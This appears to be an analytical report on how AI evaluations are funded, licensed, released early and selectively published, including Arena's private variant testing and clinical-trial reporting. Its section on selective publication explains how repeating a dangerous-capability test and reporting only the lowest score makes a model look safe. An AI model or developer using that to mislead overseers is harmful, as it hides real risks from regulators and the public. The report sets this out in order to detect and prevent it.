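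Epoch AI still does paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. *Funders* lists these clients, except for some engagements worth less than $30,000, and says that Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants. Any profit mainly subsidises its public research. When choosing partners, Epoch AI also considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. As in the invented example, firms pay for work they want and everyone else reads the published research for free.

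Developers can reasonably be expected to pay most of the cost of evaluations because, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, AI companies stand to gain the most from advanced models. But the researchers distinguish paying for an evaluation from carrying it out, and warn that an outside evaluator may also be lenient with a company if it needs repeat business. They suggest that governments act as brokers between evaluators and companies, so that evaluators depend less on contracts from the companies they test.

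The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 don't go that far. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says each large developer must commission its own auditor. Because every large developer needs an audit, an auditor can't lose the whole market by being strict, but it can lose its client to a more lenient firm.

A levy would break that connection. Every large developer would pay into a fund, and an independent body would choose the evaluators and decide what they test. If the developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.02% would raise $20 million a year, enough for about 90 evaluations like the one in the example. A company with revenue of $500 million would pay $100,000. No developer could save money by hiring a lenient evaluator, and all the results could be free.

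The levy would shift developers' pressure to the body that spends the money, which they would lobby over the rate and which tests to buy. That body could also become complacent, because it would receive its income whether or not the tests were any good. Fixing the rate and publishing the reason for each choice of evaluator would help. These are predictions, since no levy of this kind appears to exist for AI evaluations.

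Governments can fund free results too, as Britain does through AISI, but a new minister could cut the budget or lose interest. Thurnherr and colleagues worry about an ecosystem in which a government institute is a "single point of failure", and recommend keeping several sources of money. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, thinks regulators have the authority to test advanced models but lack the means to do it well. In the first half of 2026 it made five grants to improve independent evaluation and make the institutions that use it more durable.

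Philanthropy already pays for some of the best-known evaluators. METR and Epoch AI have raised enough that neither needs to charge readers. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Epoch AI received $22.7 million in October from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. In July the same donor had given it $600,000 for computing, which would cover about 16 runs as expensive as Astra's on the Erdős problems.

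METR keeps an unusual financial distance from the companies it tests. It says it has never accepted their money, and it refuses donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from developers. Computing can cost $220,000, so the credit is a substantial gift, and a developer could withdraw it after a report it disliked. METR discloses the credit, but buying its own computing would be better still, at least for tests whose results could embarrass the company that supplied the credit.

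Donors can also influence an evaluator's findings. Many donors are worried about AI, so an evaluator that depends on them may feel pressure to find danger, while one that depends on developers may feel the opposite pressure. Taking money from both doesn't cancel out the biases. An evaluator can protect against either bias by publishing a full list of its funders and committing to its methods before testing.

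### Fees meant to keep people out

The fees discussed so far cover the cost of the work. An evaluator might also charge a high price for a hazardous result in the hope that only serious professionals will buy it. Readers should be able to tell which purpose a fee serves.

A cost-recovery fee should raise no more than the evaluation cost. In the earlier example, if 150 firms pay instead of 100, the fee should fall from $2,200 to $1,467, and the evaluator should stop charging once it has recovered its $220,000. If it keeps charging $2,200 after that, the fee is either a source of profit or a barrier to access. The evaluator can publish its costs and receipts so that others can check whether the fee is still recovering costs.

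Price is a poor barrier because it selects people who have money and expect to gain from the information, and neither makes them trustworthy. Suppose four kinds of buyer want a report on how a model attacks company networks. Twenty security firms value it at $5,000 each, 30 hospitals and universities at $500, and 200 hobbyists at $50. Five criminal groups value it at $20,000, because one successful attack would earn them far more.

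| Fee | Number who buy | Share who are criminals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 255 | 2% |
| $100 | 55 | 9% |
| $1,000 | 25 | 20% |
| $6,000 | 5 | 100% |

Each increase in the fee up to $20,000 excludes more harmless readers but no criminals. The hospitals, which may be among the likeliest victims, drop out at $1,000. A fee above $20,000 would stop the criminals, but all the other readers would already have dropped out.

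These numbers are invented, and different numbers would favour the fee. If the main danger came from bored teenagers looking for a prompt that beats a model's safeguards, a $1,000 fee would deter most of them. But one buyer could post the prompt online for everyone else to use. Serious attackers may also pay with someone else's money, as happened when somebody stole METR's key and spent its credit.

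Payment can identify the buyer, and a criminal may hesitate to give a real name and a traceable bank account. But this protection comes from the identity check, which an evaluator can do without charging thousands of dollars. The evaluator can also ask what applicants will do with the material and whether they can store it safely, which can't be learned from their willingness to pay.

Vetting applicants for restricted material adds a cost for each reader, unlike publishing a report. If vetting one applicant takes five hours at $100 an hour, a $500 fee recovers the cost. The evaluator should waive the fee for hospitals and others who need the material but can't afford it, and keep charging firms. Someone who earns nothing from the fees should decide what counts as hazardous, because the evaluator could make money by moving items out of the public report and selling access to them.

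## Licensing results and selling early access

An evaluator that sells or shares a result can attach a licence, but it will have trouble enforcing it against anyone who didn't agree to it, because the law gives a bare score very little protection.

### Why a leaked score is hard to recall

Copyright covers the wording of a report but not the facts in it. In the leading American case, Feist v. Rural (1991), a telephone company called Rural refused to license its directory listings to Feist, which copied them anyway. Rural could prove the copying because four of the fictitious entries it had planted turned up in Feist's directory, but it still lost. The Supreme Court held that names and numbers are facts, and that putting them in alphabetical order takes no creativity. The number of runs in which a model broke into a network is also a fact. An index that combines many tests has a slightly better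 claim to copyright, because somebody had to choose the tests and their weights.

Evaluators may also be unable to stop others from copying their transcripts, because American copyright requires a human author. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* gives customers ownership of what the model writes, but this settles ownership only between Anthropic and an evaluator that tests its models as a customer.

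The European Union gives database makers a separate right, which lasts 15 years and stops others from taking a substantial part of a database that was expensive to compile. A single score is unlikely to count as a substantial part. In a 2004 case about horse racing, the EU's top court ruled that money spent collecting, checking or presenting data counts towards this right, but money spent creating it doesn't. An evaluator that gathers other people's scores may therefore have a stronger claim than one that runs the tests itself. American evaluators generally can't claim the right, because it belongs to database makers based in Europe.

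The remaining option is a contract, which can cover any kind of information but binds only the people who accept it. If a bank buys a report under licence and one of its employees gives the score to a journalist who publishes it, the evaluator can sue the bank. But the evaluator has no contract with the journalist or with anyone who repeats the score, and trade-secret law doesn't protect information once it is widely known.

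Some American investment banks sent stock recommendations to clients before the market opened, and a website called Theflyonthewall.com kept obtaining and publishing them. In 2011 a federal appeals court rejected the banks' claim that the site was stealing their news. The banks did win their claim about passages the site had copied word for word.

An evaluator can make leaks easier to trace by varying the wording or layout of each buyer's copy. This works for a long report, but a single figure such as "57%" is too short to carry a hidden mark. A licence therefore protects detailed material better than headline findings.

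### What the clauses do

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and the industry association MLCommons provide examples of licences for published AI test results. MLCommons runs MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, and AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots.

**Users and purposes.** Artificial Analysis' *The model intelligence API* offers free and Pro versions of its data feed to organisations with fewer than 150 employees, while larger ones need a commercial package. The company's *Website Terms of Use* (2024) allow only personal, noncommercial use of the site and forbid using it to build a competing product. The ban on competing products is understandable, but it could hinder a rival evaluator that wants to check the company's work.

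**Redistribution.** Free users of Artificial Analysis's data feed can use it only internally. Pro users get "restricted external use", and commercial customers can buy the right to put the data in their own products and reports. The company requires credit at every level. Read literally, its website terms also forbid anyone to republish any part of the site, yet its subscription page lists Reuters, the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve among those that have publicly referenced it. The company apparently doesn't mind quotation that brings it attention. It would be better if the licence said so, because cautious researchers may otherwise avoid quoting the site.

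**Quotation in advertising.** MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* have the most detailed rules here, and rely largely on the association's trademark. Anyone who quotes a score must name the organisation that submitted it, the version of the test and the system tested. Companies may compare a result only with compatible MLPerf results, and must point out differences such as the number of chips. They can't suggest that MLCommons endorses a product, and must label any result it hasn't reviewed as "unverified".

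AILuminate is much stricter. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* let people quote official grades but prohibit them from publishing any other result, including one from the practice tests. Without this ban, a developer could tune its chatbot on the practice questions and then advertise the grade. But the ban also prevents an independent researcher from publishing a finding that a chatbot does badly. MLPerf's "unverified" label deals with misleading advertising without stopping researchers from publishing.

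**Training.** A data seller may worry that a chatbot trained on its reports will reproduce them for free. The *Additional terms* of CB Insights, which sells market research, forbid users to train AI models on the analysis its Page Insights tool produces. For an evaluator, keeping test questions and transcripts out of training data matters more. The evaluator can put a unique random string in each document and check whether a new model can complete it. If the model can, it has probably seen the document, but a failure doesn't show that it hasn't.

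Buyers of restricted material should agree to keep it on named accounts, log who opens it and report leaks quickly. These terms are of little use for a table of scores that will be public in a month.

**Expiry.** A licence can end in open publication on a fixed date. Anyone can then copy and redistribute the result as long as they credit the source, as with the data described in Epoch AI's *Use this data*. Epoch AI notes that test questions still belong to whoever wrote them, and that data from outside projects keeps its original licence. Likewise, an expiry clause can release only material that the evaluator has the right to release.

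**Penalties.** MLCommons expects a violator to take down the offending material within three business days. It can then demand a correction, criticise the violator in public, ban it from submitting results or permanently mark its results as non-compliant. These penalties work because hardware companies want to appear in the rankings and because submitters have to sign a trademark licence and either join MLCommons or sign a test agreement. A journalist has much less to lose. Artificial Analysis can end a visitor's access at any time and for any reason. This rule is simple to enforce, but it would let Artificial Analysis cut off a critic. Ending access only for a stated breach would be fairer.

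### When the vendor forbids customers to publish

A DeWitt clause is a software licence term that forbids customers from publishing benchmark results without the vendor's permission. It is named after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose 1982 tests found that Oracle's database was very slow. DeWitt told eWeek that Oracle's Larry Ellison phoned his head of department and demanded that the university fire him. The university refused. Oracle began banning the publication of benchmark results in its licences, and most competitors copied it, although DeWitt said that IBM didn't.

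The DeWitt clause has lasted for decades. Oracle terms posted by the reseller DLT (2025) still ban publishing benchmark results, and another version from DLT allows it only with Oracle's prior written consent. *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal* argues that the clause does most of its harm by deterring researchers from starting work that they expect to be unable to publish. Customers who see a few flattering benchmarks therefore can't tell how many unflattering ones researchers never ran.

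Vendors fairly complain that a competitor can configure a rival's product badly, publish the poor result and call it research. But a ban is an excessive response, and some companies have found others. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) announced that the company was dropping its own clause. Amazon's cloud business was more combative. Under its terms at the time, quoted in Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020), customers agreed that Amazon could benchmark their products and publish the results, even if the customers' own licences prohibited it.

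American law offers some protection. In 2003 a New York court stopped the security company Network Associates from using a clause that barred reviews without its consent, mainly because the wording misled customers about their rights. A 2016 federal law voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. That law may not help a company that tests a product, or anyone who negotiated an individual contract.

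AI providers' standard terms don't appear to have revived the DeWitt clause in any way that matters in practice. Artificial Analysis aims to test leading models within 24 hours of release and publishes the scores, good or bad. If a big developer bans publishing benchmark results, it has either made an exception or chosen not to enforce the ban.

Other terms could still restrict evaluators. OpenAI's *Business terms* prohibit customers from trying to discover the underlying components of its systems, or using outputs to develop competing AI models. Publishing a score breaks neither rule, but a researcher who probes how a safeguard works might break the first. One who fine-tunes a general model on GPT-6 Astra's transcripts, to see whether the dangerous skill transfers, might break the second. OpenAI makes an exception for models that mainly classify data, which should cover some automated graders.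 *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found that they varied substantially in strictness. An evaluator that tests several models under one plan should therefore check each provider's terms, starting with a search for the word "benchmark".

These terms apply to ordinary customers. An evaluator that tests a model before launch signs a separate contract, and if that contract requires the developer's consent to publish the results, the requirement can work like a DeWitt clause.

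### Two seconds for $6,000 a month

Paid early access combines all three restrictions. The buyer pays a fee to see a result before the public does, and the licence forbids sharing the result until publication. No evaluator of advanced AI models appears to sell its findings this way. The closest practice is MLPerf's timetable, which lets companies that submitted results publish them on the official date and makes everyone else wait another two weeks to publish theirs. This gives submitters a head start in advertising, but it doesn't let anyone see a result early.

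Finance has a much better-documented example. The University of Michigan surveys American households and turns their answers into an index of consumer sentiment, which can move share prices. Hu, Pan and Wang (2017), in *Early peek advantage?*, describe how the news company Thomson Reuters bought the exclusive right to distribute the index in 2007 for more than $1 million. On release days the index came out in stages:

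| Time | Who received it |
|---|---|
| 9:54:58 | About a dozen high-speed traders, each paying more than $6,000 a month |
| 9:55:00 | Other Thomson Reuters subscribers |
| 10:00:00 | The public |

Twelve clients paying $6,000 a month to get the index two seconds early would pay a total of $864,000 a year. Before 2007, the university sold the index directly to about 150 subscribers, who promised not to leak it, but the media routinely got the figures from them soon after each announcement.

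In July 2013 the New York Attorney General, Eric Schneiderman, announced that Thomson Reuters would stop the two-second sales while he investigated. He argued that two seconds was more than enough for high-speed traders to take unfair advantage of everyone else. Thomson Reuters had at first resisted and maintained that its pricing was legal, according to a New York Times report quoted by Roush (2013) in *Thomson Reuters to suspend early peeks at consumer confidence data*. The Baron's *Thomson Reuters suspends early release of key data* (2013) reports that the company's clients would still get the index five minutes before the public.

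The intervention was controversial because selling early access was normal. ABI's *Regulators Examining Sales of Early Financial Data* notes that federal securities regulators had mostly been comfortable with it. Benton Institute's *Regulators Examining Sales of Early Financial Data* mentions a new Dow Jones service that would give higher-paying subscribers news articles two minutes early. In *Is providing information early a crime?*, Roush (2013) recounts that Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of The Wall Street Journal, pointed out that the Journal wasn't free either.

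No court settled the matter. A university spokesman told the Ann Arbor Observer that there had been "no official action" over the early release. According to the Observer's *Insider Trading 2.0*, Bloomberg won the next contract, paid the university $2 million a year and released the index to everyone at once. The university therefore kept earning money from its survey after early access ended. The New York Attorney General welcomed the deal.

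### Whether the early sales hurt other investors

Hu and colleagues studied trading in futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. On release days from 2009 to June 2013, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 contracts in the first second of early access, compared with 87 a second on days without news. When the released index was worse than expected, prices fell by about 0.10% in that second, with 89% of the fall in the first fifth of a second. Prices then stopped drifting, and by 9:55:00 ordinary investors were trading at prices that already reflected the news.

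To find out whether early access caused this, Hu and colleagues compared the Michigan index with a survey of service companies that had no early release. Prices kept drifting for several seconds after that survey came out. Once Thomson Reuters stopped selling two-second early access, prices began to drift after the Michigan index too. The comparison is fairly convincing evidence that early access sped up the adjustment. It did so because the fast traders competed with each other first, which used up their advantage. With a simultaneous release, they would have traded against slower investors instead.

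Some traders could still have lost money. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Tiered Information Disclosure*, looked at individual shares and found that traders who bought or sold aggressively during the two seconds earned substantial profits, and other traders took the other side of those trades. Hu and colleagues reply that ordinary investors could stay out of the market for two seconds, but this works only if they know about the arrangement, which the same paper reports came to wide attention only through press coverage in June 2013. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that prices adjusting faster doesn't prove that the market as a whole was better off.

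I am wary of using these findings to defend early access to AI results, because the Michigan index is a single number that a computer can interpret instantly, while investors take much longer to work out what a new AI model means. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% on 27 January, when investors decided that the model might reduce demand for its chips. If a fund had received a private assessment of R1 a month early, it could have traded quietly for weeks. If only one or two funds bought early access, instead of a dozen, there would also be little competition to push prices towards the right level.

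### AI results that could move markets

Many companies that build advanced models are publicly traded or have a publicly traded parent. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are listed in the United States, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic would matter to investors even without listings, because Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet have stakes in Anthropic. A result can also affect companies that have nothing to do with the model. Zero Energy is an example, because a test in which AI defeats a well-secured network could change what investors think of security firms.

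Regulation FD, the main American fair-disclosure rule, covers listed companies and the people who speak for them. If Microsoft privately told a fund manager about an important unreleased test result, it would have to tell the public at the same time, unless the manager had agreed to keep the information confidential. The rule doesn't cover most foreign companies and wouldn't normally cover an independent evaluator.

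Insider-trading law might restrict early sales, depending on how the evaluator got the result. If it tested an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, selling the finding to traders would break that agreement and could expose both the evaluator and the traders to prosecution. If it tested a public model at its own expense, it owns the result, and selling it early looks much more like the Michigan arrangement. European law is stricter because it focuses on the information itself. An institution's published research can count as inside information if the market routinely expects it and it helps to set prices, so evaluators need to be more careful as they become better known.

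Prediction markets are easier to exploit. People bet on, for example, which company's model will top Arena's ranking at the end of the month, and the ranking determines who wins. Someone who sees the ranking a day early knows the answer and doesn't have to guess how investors will react. An evaluator whose scores settle bets shouldn't sell them early to anyone, and should ban its own staff from betting.

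### Is a head start worth selling?

The best argument for paid early access is that it raises money without keeping results secret permanently. A student who can't pay gets the results free after a month, whereas under a permanent paywall they would never see them. Firms pay because seeing results early is worth a lot to them, and much less to most researchers. If nobody would run the test without that money, a month's wait is a minor drawback.

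The main objection is that the evaluator earns more by making everyone else wait longer. Suppose 40 firms would each pay $50 for every day of head start:

| Delay | Income |
|---|---|
| 14 days | $28,000 |
| 30 days | $60,000 |
| 90 days | $180,000 |
| 110 days | $220,000 |

To pay for the $220,000 evaluation in the previous section, the evaluator would have to hold the result back for 110 days, by which time an open-weight model might have the same ability. Agreeing on the delay before testing, as recommended earlier, reduces the temptation to extend it, but the evaluator will still want a longer delay for the next test.

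The unfairness of early access also matters more for AI than it did for the Michigan index. An ordinary investor could avoid trading for two seconds, but a hospital can't stop being a target for a month while security firms read about the latest attacks. Giving defenders the result for free solves this, but the security firms and banks that need a cyber result most would probably have paid the most for it. The remaining paying customers are mainly investors and rival developers, who have the weakest claim to hear first.

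Paid early access is a poor way to fund tests of dangerous capabilities, which need money from a levy, a government or a donor. It makes more sense for tests of ordinary usefulness, such as whether a model can do a company's accounts, because firms will pay for details and waiting for the results puts nobody in danger.

### A sample licence

The terms below are for a test of that kind, run on models already on sale. Everyone gets the headline score on the first day, so the evaluator sells early access only to the detailed results. The terms are a suggestion, and an evaluator would need a lawyer to adapt them.

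| Clause | Term |
|---|---|
| Free from day 1 | The headline score, its uncertainty, the test conditions and any safety warning |
| Sold early | Scores for each task, detailed analysis and harmless transcripts, for 30 days |
| Permitted users | Named staff of the buyer, for its own decisions |
| Safety users | Regulators, network defenders, hospitals and safety researchers get the same material free on day 1, and may warn anyone at risk |
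| Trading | No one with early access may trade affected shares or prediction-market contracts before publication |
| Quotation | Advertisements must give the model version, date and test conditions, and can't imply endorsement |
| Training | No training on the early material before it is published, and none on live test questions at any time |
| Security | Individual accounts, logged access, and a report to the evaluator within 24 hours of a leak |
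| Expiry | On day 31 the evaluator publishes everything it sold, free to reuse with credit, and can't postpone the date |
| Leaks | If a substantial part leaks, the evaluator publishes the rest at once |
| Penalties | Correction within three business days, loss of access for serious breaches, and an agreed payment for leaks |
| Protected conduct | No penalty for criticising the evaluator or reporting a concern to the authorities |

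The trading ban is hard to police, since an evaluator can't look into its customers' brokerage accounts. It is still useful, because a buyer that promises to keep the material confidential and not to trade on it takes on a duty, and trading in breach of that duty may be illegal insider trading. The ban also discourages investors who want the report only to trade on it. The payment agreed for a leak should be a realistic estimate of the evaluator's loss, or an American court may refuse to enforce it.

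Suppose the evaluator announces on 1 March that a model completed 62% of its accounting tasks, and 30 firms pay $2,000 each for the details. On 4 March a hospital's security team, which got the details free, notices that the model approved most of the fake invoices in the test. The team warns other hospitals the same day, which the licence allows. On 9 March an employee of a bank that bought the details sends the scores for every task to a journalist, who publishes them. The evaluator can't make the journalist take them down, so it publishes the full report the same day and bills the bank. The other 29 buyers lose about three weeks of their head start and will probably ask for a lower price next time.

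## Checking whether restrictions hide unfavourable results

Every control described so far lets people withhold results for good reasons, but they can also use those reasons, without lying, to withhold results that are merely embarrassing. For example, a developer may send an unflattering report for a second security review but approve a flattering one the same day.

Outsiders can't detect selective publication from the published results alone. Suppose developer A runs six safety tests, passes all of them and publishes everything. Developer B runs twelve, passes six and publishes only the six passes. Both have a public record of six passes out of six, and readers don't know that B ran six other tests.

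Even if they found out, they couldn't be sure that B had acted in bad faith. Publishing a finding that a model can break into company networks is both hazardous and bad for business, so even an honest developer will withhold more bad results than good ones. To tell whether B was honest, someone has to know how many tests it ran, what it held back and why.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute of this kind is about Chatbot Arena, Arena's public leaderboard, which ranks models by popularity rather than testing them for danger. Visitors vote between two unnamed models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether some developers could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best score.

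Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find the private tests, they collected another 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and worked out which company had made each unnamed model. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it launched Llama 4. Google had 10, and the start-up Reka had one. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

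In a March 2025 experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they disclosed this and said that their experience of submitting models had prompted the study.

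The paper's simulated estimate of the advantage is its weakest part. A summary says that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but the main text gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. The two figures can't come from the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected best score.

### How much luck adds to the best of ten

The advantage is easy to calculate if the variants are equally good. Each score is then the true level plus a random error. The errors are assumed to follow a normal distribution and are measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread.

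The chance that all ten scores fall below a given level is the chance that one does, raised to the tenth power. This is 50% when each score has a 93.3% chance of falling below the level (0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). In a normal distribution, that level is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten scores has an even chance of being at least 1.5 standard deviations too high. On average, it is 1.54 standard deviations too high.

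The scores of the identical Cohere models had margins of error of roughly ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points. Collecting four times as many votes would halve that standard deviation.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the true level | Points gained by luck | Points gained with four times the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
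| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 11 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 12 |

On the usual rating scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, so the two models would be hard to tell apart in use. But a lead that small can move a model up several places in the ranking, as it did for Cohere.

Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is genuine. If true quality and random error each have a standard deviation of 11 points, the highest-scoring of ten variants scores about 24 points above average, with half of that gain due to quality and half to luck.

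The same arithmetic works in reverse for a test of dangerous capabilities, where a developer usually wants a low score. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in half of all attempts, and the developer will call it safe if it succeeds in fewer than 40% of 20 attempts. If the developer runs the test once and reports the result, there is a 13% chance that the developer will call the model safe. If the developer repeats the whole test ten times and publishes only the lowest score, the chance is 76%, even though the published report could describe its 20 attempts accurately.

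### Arena's reply and its policy now

Arena replied that the 100-point figure came from a spread the researchers chose for their simulation, not from Arena's data. That criticism is fair, since a 100-point gain from ten variants would require a standard deviation of 65. Arena put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the last figure in the table above. It also said that the margins of error for the identical models overlapped. They did, and a gap of 17 points would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. But a developer that can keep the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from such chance differences.

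Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that under a policy published in March 2024, any developer could test as many variants as it had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in the first months of 2025. But Arena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that developers could test multiple variants, so a small laboratory might reasonably not have known this before then.

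A separate problem with Llama 4 was that its original Arena score came from a different model from the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that the listed model was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena then added the downloadable version.

The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows all developers to test multiple variants before release. Arena gives them the results privately and removes the unnamed models. If one of those models later becomes public, its score is "preliminary" until it has collected enough new votes. A developer that shows a model on the site shortly before launch must confirm in writing that it will release that same model. Once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is.

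New votes help correct the inflated score, because luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second. The correction is slow if Arena also counts the old votes, and the policy doesn't say that Arena discards them. If a variant gained 17 points by luck over 3,000 votes, about 8 of those points would remain after another 3,000 votes, and fewer than 2 after 27,000 more.

The policy does much less about secrecy. Developers can withdraw an unreleased model before its score settles, and Arena doesn't promise to tell readers how many variants a company tried. Private testing also gives developers more of the prompts that visitors type in. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. When they trained a model on such data, its win rate on a related automated test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that this test has only 500 questions and uses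 a language model as the judge, so the gain on the real leaderboard is unknown.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. They also suggest a limit of three variants at a time, which is sensible. Publishing every score would stop developers from hiding results, but it might also discourage them from testing unfinished models, which Arena considers useful. Arena could instead print a note beside each new score, such as "best of 27 variants". Readers could then discount the score without seeing the other 26 scores.

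### Registering tests and logging what is withheld

The simplest way to count missing results is to register each test before running it. The entry should list the model version, the test, the number of variants and attempts, the scoring method and the expected publication date. Anyone can then ask why a report has not appeared by that date.

A developer can cheat by running a test in secret and registering it only if the result is favourable. This is easier than in medicine, where patients and doctors know that a trial took place. But a large AI test leaves computing bills and access logs, which an auditor can compare with the register. If the test questions are private, the organisation that owns them can register each request to use them.

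Registration shows that something is missing, and a public log can explain it. The evaluator adds an entry whenever it withholds all or part of a result:

| Entry | What is withheld | Reason | Who decided | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Transcripts of a network-attack test | Would help attackers | Evaluator | 1 March 2028 |
| 15 | Score of an unreleased model | Model not yet on sale | Evaluator | Launch or 30 April 2027, whichever is sooner |
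| 16 | The whole report | Developer used its exit clause | Developer | 1 June 2027 |

Unlike the first two entries, the third doesn't name a harm or an event, and it shows that the company with the most to lose made the decision. Review dates matter because a hazard may disappear without anyone having a reason to reconsider the restriction. If the evaluator renews a restriction, it should add the new reason and leave the old one visible.

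The evaluator still supplies the reasons, so someone else should be able to check them. When a researcher appeals an evaluator's refusal to share withheld material, an independent reviewer should see the full material and decide within, say, 30 days whether the stated reason applies. Neither the developer nor the evaluator should choose that reviewer case by case. The reviewer should also examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, because researchers who depend on an evaluator for future access may not want to complain.

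The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* would make some of this checking routine. Evaluators would state whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and whether the published results come from the version that the developer released. They would also record who received the results, what limited publication, and the timeline from test to release. A developer that had tested 27 variants and published results for only one would have to say so or leave a visible gap in the checklist.

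So far these are mostly requests. The project's public database covers 635 benchmarks but puts only part of the checklist into practice. It has a field for a preregistration link, but none of the benchmarks has one. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has reported a result, so it can't be checked against another. Where several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different settings or chance could explain many of these differences, but they show that a single score is weak evidence of how a model performs. The project shows which information is missing but doesn't penalise anyone for it.

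### What happened when clinical trials had to report

Medical research has used registration on a large scale. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many drug and medical device trials to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and to submit the results within a year of collecting the main data. Sponsors include companies, universities and public bodies.

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% at all by September 2019. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, and the researchers thought weak enforcement was the likely reason.

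More recent figures suggest that the problem has continued. The American drug regulator, the FDA (2026), found no submitted results for 29.6% of trials that very probably had to report them. It sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on 30 March 2026. According to King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, the regulator didn't disclose the period it had examined, so we can't tell from the figure whether compliance has improved since 2019.

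The law allows fines of up to $11,569 a day after a 30-day notice period, according to Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*, which uses the rate from when its website launched in 2018. A year of fines at that rate would total about $4.2 million. But in RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, an FDA spokesperson described the 2026 reminders as outreach to promote voluntary compliance, while warning that ignoring potential violations could lead to further action. After campaigners petitioned the FDA, it agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to penalties, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

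Public pressure alone seems to achieve little in the short term. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* describes a campaign aimed at 39 sponsors with poor compliance records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, and some sponsors got worse. The analysis had no comparison group, and a few months may be too short to finish overdue reports.

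Sponsors seem to do better when the duty is part of getting a drug approved. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, describes research on the follow-up studies that the FDA attaches to new approvals. Sponsors had completed them for nearly nine out of ten drugs and published most of the results. The regulator's leverage would explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the trials and sponsors also differ.

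AI evaluators can also penalise companies without going to court. A leaderboard can refuse to list a company's next model until the company has accounted for its last set of variants, and a government institute can publicly name a developer whose registered tests have no results.

Missing results don't always mean that someone is hiding them. Tidmarsh says in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that large companies generally report better than academic medical centres, partly because they have departments to do the paperwork. A university group may publish an AI test late because the student who ran it has left, but a developer with billions of dollars in revenue has less of an excuse for a delay.

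The medical reporting duty excludes Phase 1 trials, the earliest in humans. An AI register with a similar exception for early tests would miss all of Meta's 27 variants. Sponsors of medical trials can also get a certificate that delays publication by up to two more years. The website shows that a trial has a certificate but not which type, so the Bennett Institute has to assume the full two years for each. An AI log should therefore give the actual end date of every delay.

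For all its failures, the medical register lets outsiders calculate what share of results is missing. Nobody can do that for AI evaluations.

### An auditor's checklist

An auditor with access to the register, the log and the unpublished reports can look for these signs. Each has an innocent explanation that the auditor should rule out first.

| Sign of failure | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
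|---|---|---|
| Bad results take longer to appear | Median delay and number of extensions for good and bad results | Bad results more often need a fix before publication |
| Redactions are concentrated in bad results | Whether the same kind of information, such as a success rate, stays in good reports | Dangerous findings contain more hazardous detail |
| The evaluator refuses researchers | Whether critics are refused more often than others with similar security | The applicant can't store the material safely |
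| Marketing quotes a result that nobody can check | The full result and test conditions behind each quoted figure | The transcripts are hazardous, though the conditions rarely are |
| Registered tests have no results | Computing bills, access logs and drafts | The test broke down before it finished |
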